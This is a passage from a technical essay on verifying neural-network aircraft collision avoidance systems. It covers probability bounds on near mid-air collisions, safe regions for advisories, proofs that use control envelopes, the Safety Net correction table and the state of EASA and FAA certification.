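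A refinement called informed splitting avoids many calls to the verifier. It first runs the network at the corners of a cell. If two corners give different advisories, the cell must contain more than one, so the method can split it without calling the verifier. It splits only along the dimensions in which neighbouring corners disagree. These are the times on one processor:

| Method | Intruder's vertical rate fixed | Full range of intruder rates |
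|---|---|---|
| Uniform grid of the smallest cells | 236 seconds | about 16,000 seconds (estimate) |
| Split along every dimension | 22 seconds | 2,500 seconds |
| Informed splitting | 5.5 seconds | 656 seconds |

The full version takes 11 minutes and includes climbing and descending intruders, which the VerticalCAS reachability proofs leave out. In the worst case, the number of cells still grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so the method suits networks with a few physical inputs but would not work for one that takes camera images.

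The method also splits cells during the probability calculation, for either of two reasons. One is that a single outcome leads to cells with very different probabilities, as with the 0.10 and 0.30 in the example. The other is that the advisories on a cell's list have very different probabilities. In a simplified version of the problem, in which the intruder always descends at 90 ft/s, the thresholds for these differences had a large effect:

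| Largest difference allowed before splitting | Cells | Time on five cores | Bound on NMAC probability at τ = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No splitting during the calculation | 0.34 million | 157 seconds | 100% |
| 0.5 between next cells | 0.69 million | 218 seconds | 100% |
| 0.1 between next cells | 2.3 million | 565 seconds | 37.2% |
| 0.005 between next cells | 8.9 million | 1,546 seconds | 3.05% |
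| 0.005 between next cells and between advisories | 12 million | 6,336 seconds | 2.68% |

The networks and the motion model are the same in every row, so the entire drop from 100% to 2.68% comes from removing over-approximation. Some over-approximation probably remains in the last row. Splitting on the difference between advisories made the calculation four times longer for little gain, perhaps because the initial splitting had already dealt with most of that problem.

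### The bounds for VerticalCAS

The full calculation took about ten days on nine processor cores. It gave these upper bounds for encounters that begin 40 seconds before the loss of horizontal separation, each for the worst relative altitude:

| Vertical motion at the start | Bound on NMAC probability |
|---|---|
| Any combination within the networks' range | 6.05% |
| Both aircraft level | 4.73% |
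| Ownship climbing at 3,600 ft/min, intruder level | 4.62% |
| Both climbing at 3,600 ft/min | 4.37% |

The 6.05% comes from an encounter in which both aircraft are descending fast, the ownship at almost 6,000 ft/min and the intruder, about 660 ft below it, at about 4,700 ft/min. In early experiments, most of the over-approximation seemed to occur at high vertical rates, so this figure may be more inflated than the others. A longer calculation would probably lower it.

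Two estimates suggest the bounds aren't far too high. One applies the same kind of calculation to the original table, and the other uses 1,000 simulations from each of various starting points. For level flight, the bound was never below either estimate and stayed close to both as τ increased. Neither estimate is a guarantee, because the table calculation interpolates between grid points and the simulations are a sample.

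The risk of nearly 5% is for the least favourable starting altitude, and the average over real encounters could be much lower. The figure is also based on a poor pilot, who moves in the wrong direction one second in five.

Unlike the VerticalCAS reachability proof, the calculation also covers intruders that turn towards the ownship at the last moment. It gives each cell its own bound at each value of τ, so these encounters have a higher bound. However, it checks for an NMAC only at τ = 0, and a slow overtaking encounter could satisfy the bound then and still become an NMAC later.

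### The distribution is an assumption too

The bounds depend on how the model assigns probabilities to accelerations. Positive values here are in the advised direction:

| Situation | Acceleration and probability each second |
|---|---|
| Ownship, ordinary advisory | g/3 (50%), g/2 (30%), −g/3 (20%) |
| Ownship, strengthened advisory | g/2.5 (50%), g/2 (30%), −g/3 (20%) |
| Ownship, COC | zero, g/3 up or g/3 down (about a third each) |
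| Intruder | zero, g/8 up or g/8 down (a third each) |

The average acceleration for an ordinary advisory is exactly g/4, the same as for ICAO's standard pilot. But the model allows only the three listed values, so it never includes a pilot who holds a steady g/4.

This restriction probably matters less than the assumption that each second is independent. In the model, the chance that a pilot moves in the wrong direction for five seconds in a row is 0.2⁵, or 1 in 3,125. If instead one pilot in five misunderstood every advisory and the other four always responded correctly, pilots would still move in the wrong direction 20% of the time over many encounters. But the ownship would move in the wrong direction throughout one encounter in five, and the NMAC probability could be far above the bound.

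Real mistakes often persist, as when a pilot who can see the other aircraft ignores every advisory. The method could allow for this by computing a separate bound for each type of pilot and averaging the bounds, weighted by how common each type is. That would require reliable data on pilots, and each calculation would add about ten days at full scale.

A reachable set covers every sequence of responses within its assumed limits, whether mistakes are independent or persistent. A probability bound can account for responses that would make a reachability proof fail, but it holds only if the assumed probabilities are right. The 2021 work describes its response model as conservative and leaves other models to future research.

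### Safe regions for each advisory

The second approach began with ACAS X. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) reports that the core table has more than 29 million regions, which would create at least half a trillion cases to check. Jeannin, Platzer and others therefore proved results about the advisories instead. For each advisory, they worked out a safe region, the set of encounters in which following the advisory avoids an NMAC. Anyone can then compare the table's choices with these safe regions.

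A safe region is based on the weakest response that still complies with the advisory. Let *v* be the ownship's vertical rate, *u* the advised rate and *a* the minimum acceleration. In a climb, the ownship's height gain after *t* seconds is:

h(t) = vt + at²/2, until it reaches the advised rate

h(t) = ut − (u − v)²/(2a), afterwards

Suppose a level ownship gets "climb at 1,500 ft/min or more" ten seconds before it loses horizontal separation from a level intruder. If it accelerates at g/4 to 1,500 ft/min, it gains 211 ft in that time. The advisory is safe if the intruder is less than 111 ft above the ownship's starting altitude, because the ownship then ends up more than 100 ft above it. A pilot who accelerates harder ends up higher still, but after the standard five-second pilot delay the ownship would gain only 86 ft.

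An advisory can also be acceptable without being safe indefinitely, because the system can change it a second later. *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* uses the term "safeable" for an advisory that is safe now or can still be made safe by the strongest climb or descent available at the next step. If the intruder in the example is 150 ft above the ownship, "climb" isn't safe. It is still safeable, because the ownship can climb for one second at g/4, then reverse to a strengthened descent of 1,500 ft/min and end up about 320 ft below the intruder.

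### Thousands of counterexamples in 2019

If a network always gives a safeable advisory when one exists, an encounter that begins in a safeable state can't end in an NMAC. The 2019 work tested whether VerticalCAS networks with six layers of 45 units meet this condition. Reluplex handles only straight boundaries, so the test replaced the curved edges of the regions with straight lines. It also grouped the ownship's vertical rates into ranges of 2 ft/s and divided the regions into thin slices of τ.

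Reluplex took 11 hours to run 42,032 queries on nine parallel threads. It found counterexamples in 3,957 of them, or 9.4%. (The paper gives 9.14%, which must be a misprint.) About two-thirds of the counterexamples (2,605) were COC advisories. Counterexamples after a previous COC were most common around seven seconds before the loss of horizontal separation.

The straight lines don't seem to be the main cause. A separate test on the network for a previous COC advisory tried lines of five lengths, placed either inside or outside the curves, and found 1,476 counterexamples every time.

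Many counterexamples arise because the network must switch between climb and descend advisories at an exact point, which no neural network is likely to do. Shortly before a collision becomes unavoidable, the ownship must descend if the intruder is slightly above a certain altitude and climb if it is slightly below. The switch must be exact because the last states in which each advisory works meet at a single point. If the network switches a foot too high or too low, Reluplex finds a counterexample.

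The proposed solution is to check only states in which at least two advisories are safeable. This gives the network some room for error, but it leaves out a narrow strip of states in which only one advisory is safeable. A complete proof would also have to show that encounters never enter the strip, or that the network responds correctly inside it.

### Envelope, invariant and query

Teuber and colleagues turned the idea into a general method that uses differential dynamic logic, a formal language for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion. The theorem prover KeYmaera X can check proofs in this logic.

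The proof starts from a control envelope, a rule that defines which actions are allowed in each state and lets the controller choose any of them. It also requires an invariant, a condition that stays true as long as the controller chooses allowed actions.

Their running example is one car following another. Suppose the gap is closing at 20 ft/s and braking can reduce this speed by 10 ft/s every second. The car needs 20 ft to stop closing the gap, so the invariant requires at least that distance. The controller decides once a second, and coasting for a second uses up 20 ft. The envelope therefore allows coasting only if the gap is more than 40 ft, but it always allows full braking.

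For a network that controls the car, the verifier has to answer one question:

Is there an input that satisfies the invariant but for which the network chooses an action outside the envelope?

If the network chooses an allowed action in every state where the invariant is true, the system is safe for unlimited time. The invariant is true at the start, and each allowed action ensures that it is still true at the next decision. The verifier checks only single evaluations of the network, because the envelope proof already covers the aircraft's motion. The ten open-loop properties of the ACAS Xu networks differ mainly in that no proof connects them to safety over time.

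For aircraft, Teuber and colleagues took the envelope and invariant from the ACAS X proof by Jeannin, Platzer and others. In the basic version, as Cleaveland and colleagues present it, the system may keep its current advisory or change to one that is safe to follow indefinitely. The invariant is that the current advisory is safe to follow indefinitely.

The resulting query contains curved boundaries and up to 112 separate conditions. For one network, simply expanding the conditions could produce 39 trillion combinations. A procedure called Mosaic groups them into about 19,000 queries for an ordinary verifier. It begins with straight-line approximations, as in 2019, but then checks each apparent counterexample against the exact curves. It can do this because the network reduces to a linear formula within each small region of inputs. Mosaic therefore never misses a real counterexample or reports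 a false one.

### Two networks proven, six with counterexamples

Excluding COC, Teuber and colleagues tested eight VerticalCAS networks against an intruder in level flight. The intruder was up to 8,000 ft above or below the ownship, with 6 to 40 seconds until the loss of horizontal separation. The ownship could climb or descend at up to 6,000 ft/min.

| Previous advisory | Result | Counterexample regions | Time to first counterexample | Total time |
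|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | proven | none | none | 21 minutes |
| Do not descend | proven | none | none | 17 minutes |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 49,428 | 2 minutes | 5.5 hours |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 34,658 | 5 minutes | 5.2 hours |
| Strengthened descent, 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5,360 | 58 minutes | 4.1 hours |
| Strengthened climb, 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 11,323 | 22 minutes | 4.9 hours |
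| Strengthened descent, 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5,259 | 83 minutes | 3.7 hours |
| Strengthened climb, 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 7,846 | 32 minutes | 4.5 hours |

In one counterexample, the ownship has been told to climb and the network reverses the advisory to a descent. If the pilot follows the new advisory, the encounter ends in an NMAC six seconds later. The number of regions doesn't show how common such mistakes are, because each region could be a tiny piece of the input space.

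The proof for "do not climb" needed Mosaic's exact check because the straight-line approximations alone produced false counterexamples. This suggests that some of the 2019 counterexamples were false too. The 2019 test found 317 counterexamples after "do not climb" and "do not descend", not counting COC. But if the 2024 invariant has the form described above, the 2019 test also covered more states, because it included those in which the previous advisory no longer works but another one does.

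Proving two networks safe separately does not prove that a system that switches between them is safe. When the previous advisory is "do not climb", the network in use may advise "descend at 1,500 ft/min or more". A second later, the system switches to the network for that descend advisory, which can give an unsafe advisory. The proof shows only that an advisory from the first network would be safe if the pilot kept following it.

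Leaving out COC is also a significant restriction, because COC accounted for most of the 2019 counterexamples. An envelope for COC would need some limit on how the pilot may fly without an advisory.

The two proofs also don't extend to climbing or descending intruders, for which even a partial search found counterexamples.

### The intruder as an opponent

Cleaveland and colleagues extended the safe regions to intruders that manoeuvre. They treat an encounter as a game in which the two aircraft make independent decisions, and prove that the ownship has a winning strategy, meaning a way to avoid an NMAC whatever the intruder does within its limits. A confused pilot might make the worst possible move by accident, even though real intruders don't usually try to collide.

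The vertical game works as follows:

1. The system issues an advisory that is safe in terms of the aircraft's relative motion.
2. The ownship chooses an acceleration.
3. The intruder chooses its own acceleration, up to a limit *c*, and can change it repeatedly before the ownship responds.
4. The system may issue another advisory, and the game continues.

The intruder moves after the ownship because ACAS X tracks an intruder's position and velocity but not its acceleration. The ownship's winning strategy is to accelerate at *a* + *c*, where *a* is the minimum acceleration for the advisory, until the aircraft are separating at the required rate, and then at *c* in the same direction. Even if the intruder tries to follow, the relative acceleration is at least what the original safe region assumes, so that region still applies.

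If *a* is g/4 and the intruder can accelerate at g/8, this strategy requires the ownship to accelerate at 3g/8, or 12.1 ft/s², which is more than ICAO's standard pilot uses even after a reversal. The game limits acceleration but doesn't appear to limit vertical speed, so an intruder that accelerates at g/8 for 30 seconds reaches more than 7,000 ft/min, a climb rate many aircraft couldn't match.

A winning strategy shows only that some suitable response exists, whereas the original safe regions protect every pilot who responds at least as strongly as the advisory requires.

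In another version of the game, the intruder can change the horizontal closing speed, within limits, by turning or speeding up. τ can then fall faster than one second per second, a case the VerticalCAS reachability proof does not cover.

These proofs cover advisories rather than neural networks, but a network can also be checked against a game. Teuber and colleagues did this for a network that steers an airship around obstacles in turbulent wind, with the wind as the opponent. After training, the airship flew for 30,000 time steps in random turbulence without a crash. The verifier still found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space, because very rare sequences of gusts would make the airship crash. A bound on the probability of a crash in the same random turbulence might have been very low. Which result is more useful depends on whether real gusts are as random as the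 training assumed.

### Two proofs for all time

Julian and Kochenderfer claimed safety for all time in 2019, when their reachable set stopped changing. In 2024, Teuber and colleagues nonetheless say that closed-loop tools cover only a fixed period, and they present their own method as a first for infinite-time safety. More precisely, they claim to be the first to obtain such a guarantee for a network by reusing an existing proof from control theory.

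The statement about closed-loop tools is too broad, because Julian and Kochenderfer's grid method can cover unlimited time. It does fit the four tools that Teuber and colleagues tested on the car-following problem, which didn't include the grid method. Only one of the four proved anything, and it took 711 seconds to show that 0.009% of the states were safe for a tenth of a second. The new method took 124 seconds to prove a retrained network safe for unlimited time, except at very small distances, where the car would need a backup controller.

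The two VerticalCAS results also answer different questions:

| | Julian and Kochenderfer | Teuber and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reason the proof covers all time | the reachable set stops changing | allowed advisories preserve the invariant |
| Motion | steps of one second | continuous |
| Ownship's response | acceleration between a lower and an upper limit | at least the minimum acceleration |
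| Intruder | level | level |
| Discretisation | cells, with every region rounded up to whole cells | approximations followed by an exact check |
| States considered | those that can follow from the chosen starting states under the network's own advisories | every state that satisfies the invariant, from τ = 6 to τ = 40 |
| COC | included, within limits | left out |
| Networks | nine, with five layers of 25 units | eight, with six layers of 45 units |
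| Result | whole system proven for δ up to 5 | two networks proven, six unsafe |

A system could pass the reachability test and fail the envelope test. Suppose a network selects a poor maneuver when the intruder is at the same altitude six seconds before the loss of horizontal separation, but always starts a climb or descent early enough to prevent that situation. The envelope test would detect the mistake, but the reachability analysis would not, because the situation never arises in it. The mistake could still matter in flight if an intruder turned suddenly and created the situation.

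Because the networks were different, the published results don't show whether the 2024 counterexamples could occur in an encounter that begins normally. Running the reachability analysis on the larger networks would help answer this. Any counterexample region outside the reachable set would be harmless under that analysis's assumptions, so the regions inside it would be the ones to simulate first.

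## What a proof would count for in certification

Regulators accept collision avoidance systems mainly on evidence from simulated encounters, supported by flight tests. A reachability proof would add a different kind of evidence, and its value would depend on what the simulations already show and what regulators ask of neural networks in particular.

### How a system gets accepted today

Certification begins with a standard, in which regulators, manufacturers, pilots, controllers and operators agree on the performance a system must reach and the tests it must pass. The ACAS X standard also contains the system's logic as computer code. The FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) then tell manufacturers how to build units that meet the standard, and approve the installation of those units on each type of aircraft.

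Most of the safety evidence comes from an *encounter model*, a probabilistic description of how aircraft behave near each other. As Katz and colleagues explain, engineers updated these models before they developed ACAS X, using nine months of radar tracks from much of the continental United States. They draw a large number of encounters from the model and simulate each one. The main safety measure is the risk ratio:

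risk ratio = probability of an NMAC with the system / probability of an NMAC without it

A ratio of 0.1 means the system removes 90% of the risk. For TCAS, the simulation estimates correspond to ratios of about 0.125 with one equipped aircraft and 0.016 with two.

Simulation can only estimate these probabilities. If 1.5 million encounters produce no NMAC, the true rate could still be as high as about two in a million, at 95% confidence. Measuring a rate of one in a billion takes billions of runs, unless engineers oversample dangerous encounters and correct the estimate to account for it.

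Developers also count nuisance alerts, reversals and advisories that take an aircraft through the other's altitude, because pilots stop trusting a system that gives too many of them. Flight tests reveal problems that simulations miss. The ACAS Xa team flew 279 scripted encounters, and airline pilots later flew with the system for nine months, which led to changes in its traffic alerts and tracker.

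### Fewer collisions in total, some of them new

A system can lower the total risk and still cause collisions. These invented results are for two systems, each tested in the same million encounters:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| NMACs without the system | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Of these, NMACs the system fails to prevent | 50 | 90 |
| New NMACs the system causes | 30 | 0 |
| Total NMACs with the system | 80 | 90 |
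| Risk ratio | 0.08 | 0.09 |

System A has the better risk ratio, although it steers 30 pairs of aircraft into NMACs when they would otherwise have passed safely, as the ACAS Xu prototype did in the tail chase. The ratio alone does not show this, so the developers would have to report the NMACs a system causes separately from those it fails to prevent. A reachability analysis would not distinguish the systems either, because it would fail to prove either one safe if the encounters are within its limits.

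Suppose System C has a valid proof, and its assumptions hold in 700 of the 1,000 encounters that would have ended in an NMAC. It prevents all 700 of those NMACs. In the other 300 encounters, the pilot responds too late or the intruder turns too sharply, and System C prevents only 60% of the NMACs. That leaves 120 NMACs and a risk ratio of at least 0.12, which is higher than that of either unproven system.

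The proof would still be worth having. Bak and Tran's random simulations missed whole groups of dangerous encounters that an exhaustive search found, and System A's simulations could have done the same. A regulator would want the proof to rule out failures within the limits it assumes, and the simulations to measure how often encounters fall outside those limits and what happens when they do.

### What regulators ask of a trained component

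In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) sets out the evidence it expects for an AI system. The applicant must show that the system performs its function safely and reliably within a declared operational domain, and that validation covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions. EASA also asks how the applicant selected the training data, whether the human role is realistic, and how anyone would notice if performance deteriorated after deployment.

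EASA's concept paper on machine learning contains more detailed objectives. Issue 02, from March 2024, covers AI that assists people or cooperates with them. EASA (2026) proposed Issue 03 in June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. The proposal adds reinforcement learning and advanced automation, where the human may be remote or absent. A network that advises a pilot would probably count as assistance under Issue 02, but one that flies a drone's avoidance manoeuvres without a pilot would need Issue 03.

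These documents are guidance, but EASA has also started to write rules. In November 2025 it made a proposal in response to the EU's AI Act. EASA says it aims to support AI in the aviation domains that the Act identifies and to create a framework that could later extend to others. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that the agency is moving towards requirements for specific domains.

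The FAA is also still developing its guidance, according to Military and Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*. For now, developers must meet requirements written for conventional software. They must document what the software should do, link each function to a requirement, and show by testing that the function meets it, including when equipment fails or sensor data are poor. This process suits trained networks poorly because nobody writes their weights to meet particular requirements.

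A closed-loop proof would help with some of EASA's objectives and not others. The technical objectives below are from Issue 02, as Christensen and colleagues quote them:

| What EASA asks for | What a closed-loop proof could contribute |
|---|---|
| Verification of the trained model against its requirements | Direct evidence, if one requirement is that no encounter within stated limits ends in an NMAC |
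| Stability across the whole operational domain | Partial evidence, since the proof covers every state that can arise within its limits but allows the advisory to change often |
| Robustness in adverse conditions | Evidence only for conditions in the model, such as a pilot delay of up to three seconds |
| Bounds on how well the model generalises | No bound on the number of errors, but evidence that the errors don't cause an NMAC within the limits |
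| Verification of the model as installed on the aircraft | Evidence only if the installed network gives the same advisories as the one analysed |
| Control of the training data | None |
| A workable human role | None, though the proof states how the pilot has to respond |
| Monitoring in service | None, though its assumptions indicate what to monitor |

EASA's concept paper also has chapters on information security, ethics and explainability, which a proof about aircraft motion doesn't address.

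### The joint standard is still a draft

Manufacturers usually show compliance by following an industry standard. WG-114 at EUROCAE and G-34 at SAE International, an engineering standards body, are committees that have been writing one together for machine learning since 2019. The European version will be ED-324 and the American one ARP6983.

*ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), a set of slides for an FAA meeting, shows that in August 2025 the committees planned to publish the standard in June 2026. They were then working through about 1,800 comments from a first SAE ballot. EUROCAE's web page for the group, *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. Supporting information and worked use cases should follow in June 2027.

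The draft presented in 2025 covers only networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before deployment. The VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS networks meet this condition because their training examples come from the table. A network that learned to avoid collisions by trial and error in simulation would have to be covered by a later issue.

The limit on severity is a bigger obstacle. Aviation assigns software a development assurance level from A to E, where A covers failures that could be catastrophic and C covers those with major but less severe effects. The draft can't be used above level C. Christensen and colleagues write that an incorrect ACAS X advisory could lead to a catastrophic emergency. If a manufacturer reached the same conclusion in its hazard assessment, the first issue of the standard wouldn't apply to a collision avoidance network. A proof wouldn't change this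 by itself, because the level depends on how serious a failure would be, not how likely it is.

### A network with a table of its own errors

The Safety Net design tries to avoid the difficulty of verifying a network by correcting all its known errors. Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, published a study of it in August 2026. Engineers run the trained network at every grid point of the original table and, wherever its advisory differs from the table's, store the table's advisory in a second, smaller table. In flight, the system rounds the current state to the nearest grid point and looks for that point in the smaller table. If the point is there, the system uses the stored advisory. Otherwise, it uses the network's.

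Even a poor network would give the right advisory at every grid point in this design, but it would need more corrections. The study therefore compared networks of different shapes to find the smallest total size for the network and its corrections. The best networks had three to five hidden layers of about 50 to 100 units and agreed with the table at no fewer than 97% of grid points. Networks trained only to pick the best advisory needed far fewer corrections than networks trained to reproduce all the scores.

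Christensen and colleagues compare the final sizes with the 4 GiB that they say ACAS X needs. On that basis, the HorizontalCAS version is almost three orders of magnitude smaller and the VerticalCAS version more than one. But 4 GiB is the size for a much larger system. The last two rows of this table give the sizes of ordinary tables for the same grids, calculated from the number of grid points:

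| | HorizontalCAS | VerticalCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Grid points where the network is right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Table of corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Complete Safety Net | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Ordinary table with every score | 41 MiB | 1,252 MiB |
| Ordinary table with only the best advisory | 2.1 MiB | 35 MiB |

The Safety Nets are only about nine and six times smaller than their own full tables. For these small systems, they save no space over a plain table that stores one byte for the best advisory at each grid point, which would be smaller and behave identically. More compact storage could shrink the VerticalCAS Safety Net to about 20 MiB, by the study's estimate, but packing two advisories into each byte would also halve the plain table.

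The full ACAS X has far more states, and Christensen and colleagues expect a Safety Net for it to be considerably larger than theirs. They present their results as a demonstration of the method. A full-scale version would also have to keep all the scores, because ACAS X needs them to handle uncertain positions and several intruders.

### What "100% correct" means

The study claims 100% correct outputs, meaning that the Safety Net gives the same advisory as the table at every grid point. This is useful for certification because the table comes from the ACAS X standard, whose developers have already tested the table in simulations and flight tests. A manufacturer whose compressed version behaves identically could rely on the same evidence.

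But a copy also has the table's faults, including the small NMAC risk that the table's designers accepted to avoid nuisance alerts. Even a perfect Safety Net will cause any collision that the original table would cause.

The claim also leaves open what happens between grid points. The original system interpolates, meaning that it blends the scores of the surrounding points, while the Safety Net uses the nearest point alone. In this invented example, the intruder is 10,200 ft away and the nearest grid points are at 9,000 and 11,000 ft:

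| Distance | Score for a turn | Score for COC | Advisory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 ft (grid point) | −10 | −30 | turn |
| 11,000 ft (grid point) | −20 | −18 | COC |
| 10,200 ft, interpolated | −16 | −22.8 | turn |
| 10,200 ft, nearest point | −20 | −18 | COC |

The two systems agree at both grid points but give different advisories between those points, so a manufacturer couldn't simply reuse the evidence for the interpolated table.

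The rounding is coarse: HorizontalCAS has a grid point every 9° of bearing, so the rounded bearing can be wrong by up to 4.5°. At 10,000 ft, an error of 4.5° shifts the intruder's apparent position about 785 ft to the side. Julian and Kochenderfer's proof failed with position errors of 500 ft at that distance. Rounding is less harmful than a sensor error of the same size because it always gives the same result for the same position. However, a small movement can still make the input jump by 9°.

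An earlier Safety Net for ACAS Xu covered the space between grid points by dividing the states into continuous boxes, with the table's grid points as corners. Its developers used verification tools to check that, throughout each box, the network could give only advisories consistent with the table's. They added the boxes that failed to the correction table. This is a stronger guarantee, but it covered only 304,000 boxes, for one pair of speeds and τ = 0. The 2026 study covers every value of τ in the table, though it checks only single points.

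Neither design shows that encounters end safely. The existing HorizontalCAS proof doesn't show this either, because the 2026 version gives both aircraft a speed of 200 ft/s, and Julian and Kochenderfer couldn't verify safety at equal speeds. But the rounding does make a new proof more practical, because every state that rounds to the same grid point gets the same advisory, and Bak and Tran's backward search relies on this. Running that search on a Safety Net would directly test whether the table's advisories can lead to an NMAC.

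### Assumptions as operating limits

EASA's idea of a declared operational domain gives the assumptions of a proof a natural place in certification. The manufacturer could declare them as limits within which the guarantee applies. Some of these limits are under the operator's control and others aren't:

| Assumption | Who can ensure it | Possible check in flight |
|---|---|---|
| The ownship climbs or descends at no more than 2,500 ft/min | Pilot or autopilot | Compare the measured vertical rate with the limit |
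| The ownship responds in time and accelerates as assumed | An autopilot more reliably than a pilot | Compare the acceleration with the advisory |
| Position errors stay within a stated bound | Equipment makers, in part | Read the accuracy that the intruder reports with its position |
| There is only one intruder | Nobody on board | Count the aircraft being tracked |
| The intruder flies straight or level | Nobody on board | Estimate its turn or climb from its track |

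Checks on the intruder may come too late. An intruder at 185 ft/s that begins to turn at 1° per second takes almost 14 seconds to move 304 ft from its original path, which is the position error that US rules allow for ADS-B. Position reports alone might therefore not reveal the turn any sooner. Broadcast velocity would help, but only for intruders that transmit it accurately.

When an assumption fails, the guarantee no longer holds, but the encounter doesn't necessarily become dangerous. Switching the system off would usually be the wrong response, because the pilot may still need it. For example, an intruder that suddenly turns towards the ownship breaks the HorizontalCAS assumptions just when the pilot most needs an advisory. The system could keep following the network without a guarantee or hand over to a backup, such as simpler rules with wider safety margins. The backup might reverse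 an advisory that the pilot has just begun to follow, so the proof or the simulations would have to include the handover.

The Safety Net can use a simple comparison to detect a state outside the table's range, but Christensen and colleagues leave the response to the rest of the aircraft system.

The guarantee can also resume during an encounter after an assumption has failed. Suppose a VerticalCAS pilot accelerates too weakly for two seconds and then responds normally. If the encounter is still in a cell in the reachable set for the current τ and previous advisory, the proof applies again from that moment, provided its assumptions hold from then on. A monitor that stored the reachable set could check in flight whether the cell is in it. VerticalCAS has about 5.9 million combinations of cell and previous advisory, so storing one bit for each would take about 0.7 MB.

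Operational records could show how often a proof's assumptions hold. TCAS and ACAS X broadcast a report whenever they issue an advisory, and researchers, operators and regulators already collect these reports to look for problems. Combined with surveillance data on both aircraft, the reports could provide a measured figure to replace the invented 700 in 1,000 for System C. Because many pilots don't follow their advisories at all, a proof may cover a much smaller share of encounters for crewed aircraft than for drones that respond automatically.
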